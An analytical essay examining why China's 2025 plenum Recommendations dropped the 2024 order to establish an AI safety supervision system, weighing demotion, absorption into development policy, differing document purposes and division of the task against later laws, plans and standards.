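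The AI order's absence from the 2025 text would be more significant if the drafters had kept most of the other institutions that the Party ordered in 2024. Items 5 to 8 of the 2024 Decision, on companies, markets and new industries, are a reasonable sample. In the official English version, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution on Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), these items contain about 14 orders to create a law, system, market or mechanism, depending on how strictly one reads verbs such as "develop" and "foster".

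| Order in the 2024 Decision | In the 2025 Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Private sector promotion law | Already passed; to be implemented |
| Mechanism to increase funding for industries of the future | Repeated, still with "establish" |
| Unified market for urban and rural construction land | Repeated |
| National market for technology and data | Repeated, in two separate items |
| Personal bankruptcy system (to be explored) | Missing |
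| System to protect commercial secrets | Missing |
| System to assess state companies' strategic missions | Missing |
| System to evaluate private companies' credit | Missing |
| Unified national electricity market | Missing |

Five more are missing as well:

- value-added accounting for state companies
- unified platforms for trading public resources
- a system for managing intellectual property
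- a mechanism for long-term government investment
- a mechanism for market-led growth in investment

The Party kept some of the broader aims, such as protecting intellectual property, but left out the institutions. Excluding the law that legislators had already passed, ten of the remaining 13 orders are absent from the 2025 text.

So it was normal for a 2024 order to be missing from the 2025 text, and the absence of the AI order is by itself only weak evidence that the Party has demoted it. Suppose the drafters always omit orders the Party has demoted, and also omit ten in every 13 of those it still wants. An omission then multiplies the odds of demotion by only 1.3, which would raise a 50% estimate to about 57%. The true effect could be larger, because the Party may have lost interest in some of the ten missing orders too.

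These are mostly economic measures, so orders about supervision make a closer comparison. In 2025 the Party repeated its orders on a supervision system for fixed sources of pollution, safety supervision of social security funds, and supervision of the platform economy, but not its order on biosafety. Officials were already supervising the three repeated areas, so the drafters may have kept tasks that a ministry was in the middle of carrying out. That cannot fully explain the selection, because the 2024 order on biosafety was also to "improve" something that existed.

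The pollution clause is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the omission means nothing. In it, the drafters included a supervision system that the Party had already mentioned in 2024, and asked officials to implement it faster.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The Party may have given safety supervision a lower priority, or made it part of development policy. The two texts may also have different purposes, since the 2024 order runs until 2029 and does not need repeating. Or the leadership may have divided the task between security organs and lawmakers. Each explanation fits the October 2025 text, so evidence for choosing between them has to come from the law, plan and rules that followed.

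| Explanation | What should have followed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Party demoted supervision | Legislators and planners avoid the term; agencies write no new binding rules | Legislators used it within a week; the Outline brought it back; binding rules took effect in July 2026 |
| Development policy absorbed it | Safety clauses return beside growth goals and in softer wording; rules cost industry little | Largely so, apart from some strict rules on companion apps |
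| The two texts have different purposes | Other 2024 orders are missing too; the Outline restores the AI order | Most others are missing; the Outline restores part of the order |
| Security organs and lawmakers divided the task | A law with powers and duties; signs of security work on AI | One declaratory article and no general law; regulators and a standards committee did most of the work |

These predictions are easy to write now that the results are known, and some of the results were under way before the plenum. For example, legislators discussed changes to the Cybersecurity Law in September 2025. Work that began earlier is evidence of what the Chinese state was trying to do at the time, but not of how agencies responded to the Recommendations.

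#### Demotion

The least plausible explanation is that the Party had lost interest in supervising AI. Five days after the plenum closed, the Party-controlled legislature adopted an article promising to "strengthen" AI safety supervision. Legislators would hardly have added that promise if the leadership had just decided against it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* took even this declaratory article as a sign of continued attention to AI safety.

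The same newsletter describes continuing work on AI emergency response, another subject missing from the Recommendations. On 22 September 2025, TC260 published guidelines on the emergency response to AI risks that Xi had called for in April. The committee divided incidents into harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks, and graded them on four levels of severity. Companies are supposed to prepare response teams, hold drills, monitor their models and report significant incidents to regulators. The planners put AI emergencies into the Outline in March 2026, so their omission from the Recommendations in October did not mean the Party had lost interest.

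The Carnegie Endowment noted TC260's growing concern with extreme risks before the plenum. By September 2026, the committee had issued version 3.0 of its Framework, and Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

Xi continued to raise AI safety abroad. About a week after the plenum, he said at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction". The Outline's chapter on AI governance uses the same three adjectives.

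A narrower version of the demotion argument is harder to dismiss. The Party may still want supervision but no longer want the separate system it ordered in 2024. The change of verb from "establish" to "improve" supports this. That change dates from Xi's speech in April 2025, so if the leadership did lower its ambitions, it probably did so before the Recommendations, while officials were beginning to see the existing rules as the start of a system.

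The treatment of biology also supports this narrower version. The October 2025 recommendations dropped both biology and AI from public safety, but the Outline restored biology and not AI.

#### Absorption into development policy

The wording of later AI clauses, and where they appear, fit this explanation well. Legislators, planners and the agencies behind the 2026 opinions on AI agents all placed safety beside the promotion of AI or the digital economy. Kong and Li, researchers in Singapore, argue in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (2026) that the Recommendations formalised AI's rise from a support for the digital economy to a central driver of modernisation. A government that expects AI to drive modernisation has good reason to judge safety rules partly by their effect on growth.

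Officials also tended to soften rules when revising them, as Chongqing did with its AI plan. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI judged that the final national rules on companion apps were softer overall than the draft.

Those same rules, however, are the best evidence that safety need not always give way when it is absorbed into development policy. Regulators banned virtual partners for minors, a product that companies could have sold. If officials cared about safety only where it helped growth, they would probably have chosen labels and age warnings instead.

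The counterexample applies only narrowly, because the Party has long accepted costs to industry to protect children online. A better test would be a powerful general-purpose model that companies wanted to use immediately but regulators thought unsafe. None of the rules issued by late 2026 clearly required a regulator to stop the release of such a model, so there was no such case to judge by.

#### Different purposes

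The timing of the plenums makes this explanation more plausible. According to the East Asian Institute in Singapore (EAI, 2026), a Fourth Plenum normally deals with Party governance and a Fifth with the five-year plan. This time the Third Plenum was nine months late, which pushed the plan onto the Fourth Plenum's agenda. The leadership therefore wrote the Recommendations only 15 months after the Decision, its list of reforms, with no plenum in between. Most of those reforms were unfinished, and repeating them all would have made the Recommendations largely duplicate the Decision.

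The control sample confirms that the drafters did not try to repeat them. The Outline also restored much of the missing detail. In 2026, the state press was still using almost the same wording as the 2024 order.

A difference in purpose can explain why the October 2025 text left out the 2024 order on AI safety, but not why the wording was weaker when the subject returned in the March 2026 Outline. The planners had room for detail by then, and they used a plain "establish" for housing safety and for AI's effects on jobs, but not for AI safety. If they had only been waiting for a suitable document in which to repeat the 2024 order unchanged, the Outline was the obvious place for it.

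The Outline did not need to repeat the order either, since the deadline is still 2029. But defending the explanation this way makes it very hard to test, because any silence or weaker phrase before 2029 would be consistent with it, and only a missed deadline would count against it.

#### Division of the task

There is some evidence that security officials took an interest in AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* called the growing attention to AI safety in national security planning a noteworthy development of early 2025. It cited an essay that warned of technological risks and called for better risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Soon after the plenum, Concordia AI summarised an interview with Li Yan, an institute director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. Li named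 loss of control over advanced, self-learning AI as one of two global dangers and described risk supervision as part of China's response.

Item 50 of the Recommendations would give security organs a mandate for such work, but none had published rules for testing AI models. The lack of published rules is only weak evidence that they were not doing this work, because security agencies would keep much of what they do secret. They could be secretly studying how Chinese models might help an attacker. Such research would still not amount to supervision in the 2024 sense, because developers cannot follow rules they have never seen.

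Lawmakers did less than this explanation predicts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the legislative plans for 2025 showed no rush to pass an AI law, and a general AI law was still unfinished in November 2026. Lawmakers had enough ideas to draw on, since by spring 2026 a third group of legal scholars, at Nanjing University, had proposed a comprehensive law. The group wanted a short "basic law" that stated principles and left the details to later regulations.

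Most of the practical work went to regulators and technical committees. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the internet regulator was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the Framework. The regulator returned to binding rules in 2026, but work on standards continued. A 90-page report on AI agents from a major standards body identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards.

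The state did divide the work, but not in the way this explanation implies. The internet regulator took on companion apps, the industry ministry took on ethics reviews, and standards committees took on much of the technical detail. But there is no public document in which the leadership assigned the 2024 order to these bodies or made one of them responsible for completing it. Each may just have been doing its usual job rather than following a plan.

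Each explanation accounts for only part of the change. The difference in purpose is enough to explain why the October 2025 text omitted the order. Absorption into development policy better explains the softer wording and new location of the later clauses. The division of work explains why rules kept appearing while the system itself did not.

### Analysts on continuity and change

Few analysts have directly compared how the two plenum texts treat AI. Most have compared the texts as a whole, or compared the new five-year plan with the one from 2021, so their views are only indirectly relevant.

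Several analysts saw continuity between the two plenums. Brookings, an American think tank, called continuity the main theme of the Fourth Plenum. Dessein and Roctus (2025), of the Egmont Institute in Brussels, wrote that the new plan's focus reinforced the Third Plenum's commitments. If the Party was building on the Third Plenum's Decision as a whole, it probably had not abandoned the AI clause.

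The strongest reply is that general continuity is compatible with dropping many particular reforms, as the control sample shows. Dessein and Roctus list the commitments they mean: the domestic market, welfare, scientific self-reliance, better production and national security. AI supervision could fall under national security, but it could also be dropped without changing the list.

Brookings also described a subtle shift in priorities. The previous plan put technological self-reliance first and a modern industrial system second. The Recommendations reverse the order, with industry in chapter III and science in chapter IV. This fits a growing interest in putting technology to use, which is also the purpose of AI Plus.

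The argument that safety lost ground relies mainly on this enthusiasm for deployment. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Chorzempa observed that "point after point" in the plan calls for China to "accelerate" the development and spread of AI. This reminded him of the Trump administration's support for "accelerationists" over more cautious voices. He was writing about the Outline, but the Recommendations also use "accelerate" for AI innovation, which the 2024 order did not.

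A government can speed up deployment and strengthen controls at once, and the Outline does contain more on AI safety than either plenum text. Some readers found it restrained. The Star reported that Beijing had emphasised "safe and orderly" development amid worldwide anxiety about AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models. But caution about how fast to adopt AI is different from supervision. A hospital, for example, can introduce a model in an orderly way without anyone testing what else it can do.

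Concordia AI made the most detailed case that AI safety had not lost priority. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, it found no sharp break with the AI policy of 2024 and 2025, and considered the amount of safety content notable for a document mainly about economic and social development. It also judged that the new plan covered AI governance in much more depth than the 2021 plan did.

This is good evidence that AI safety is more prominent than it was five years earlier. It is less helpful for judging what became of the 2024 order to establish a new system, because Concordia AI compared the safety clauses mainly with the 2021 plan and Xi's 2025 statements.
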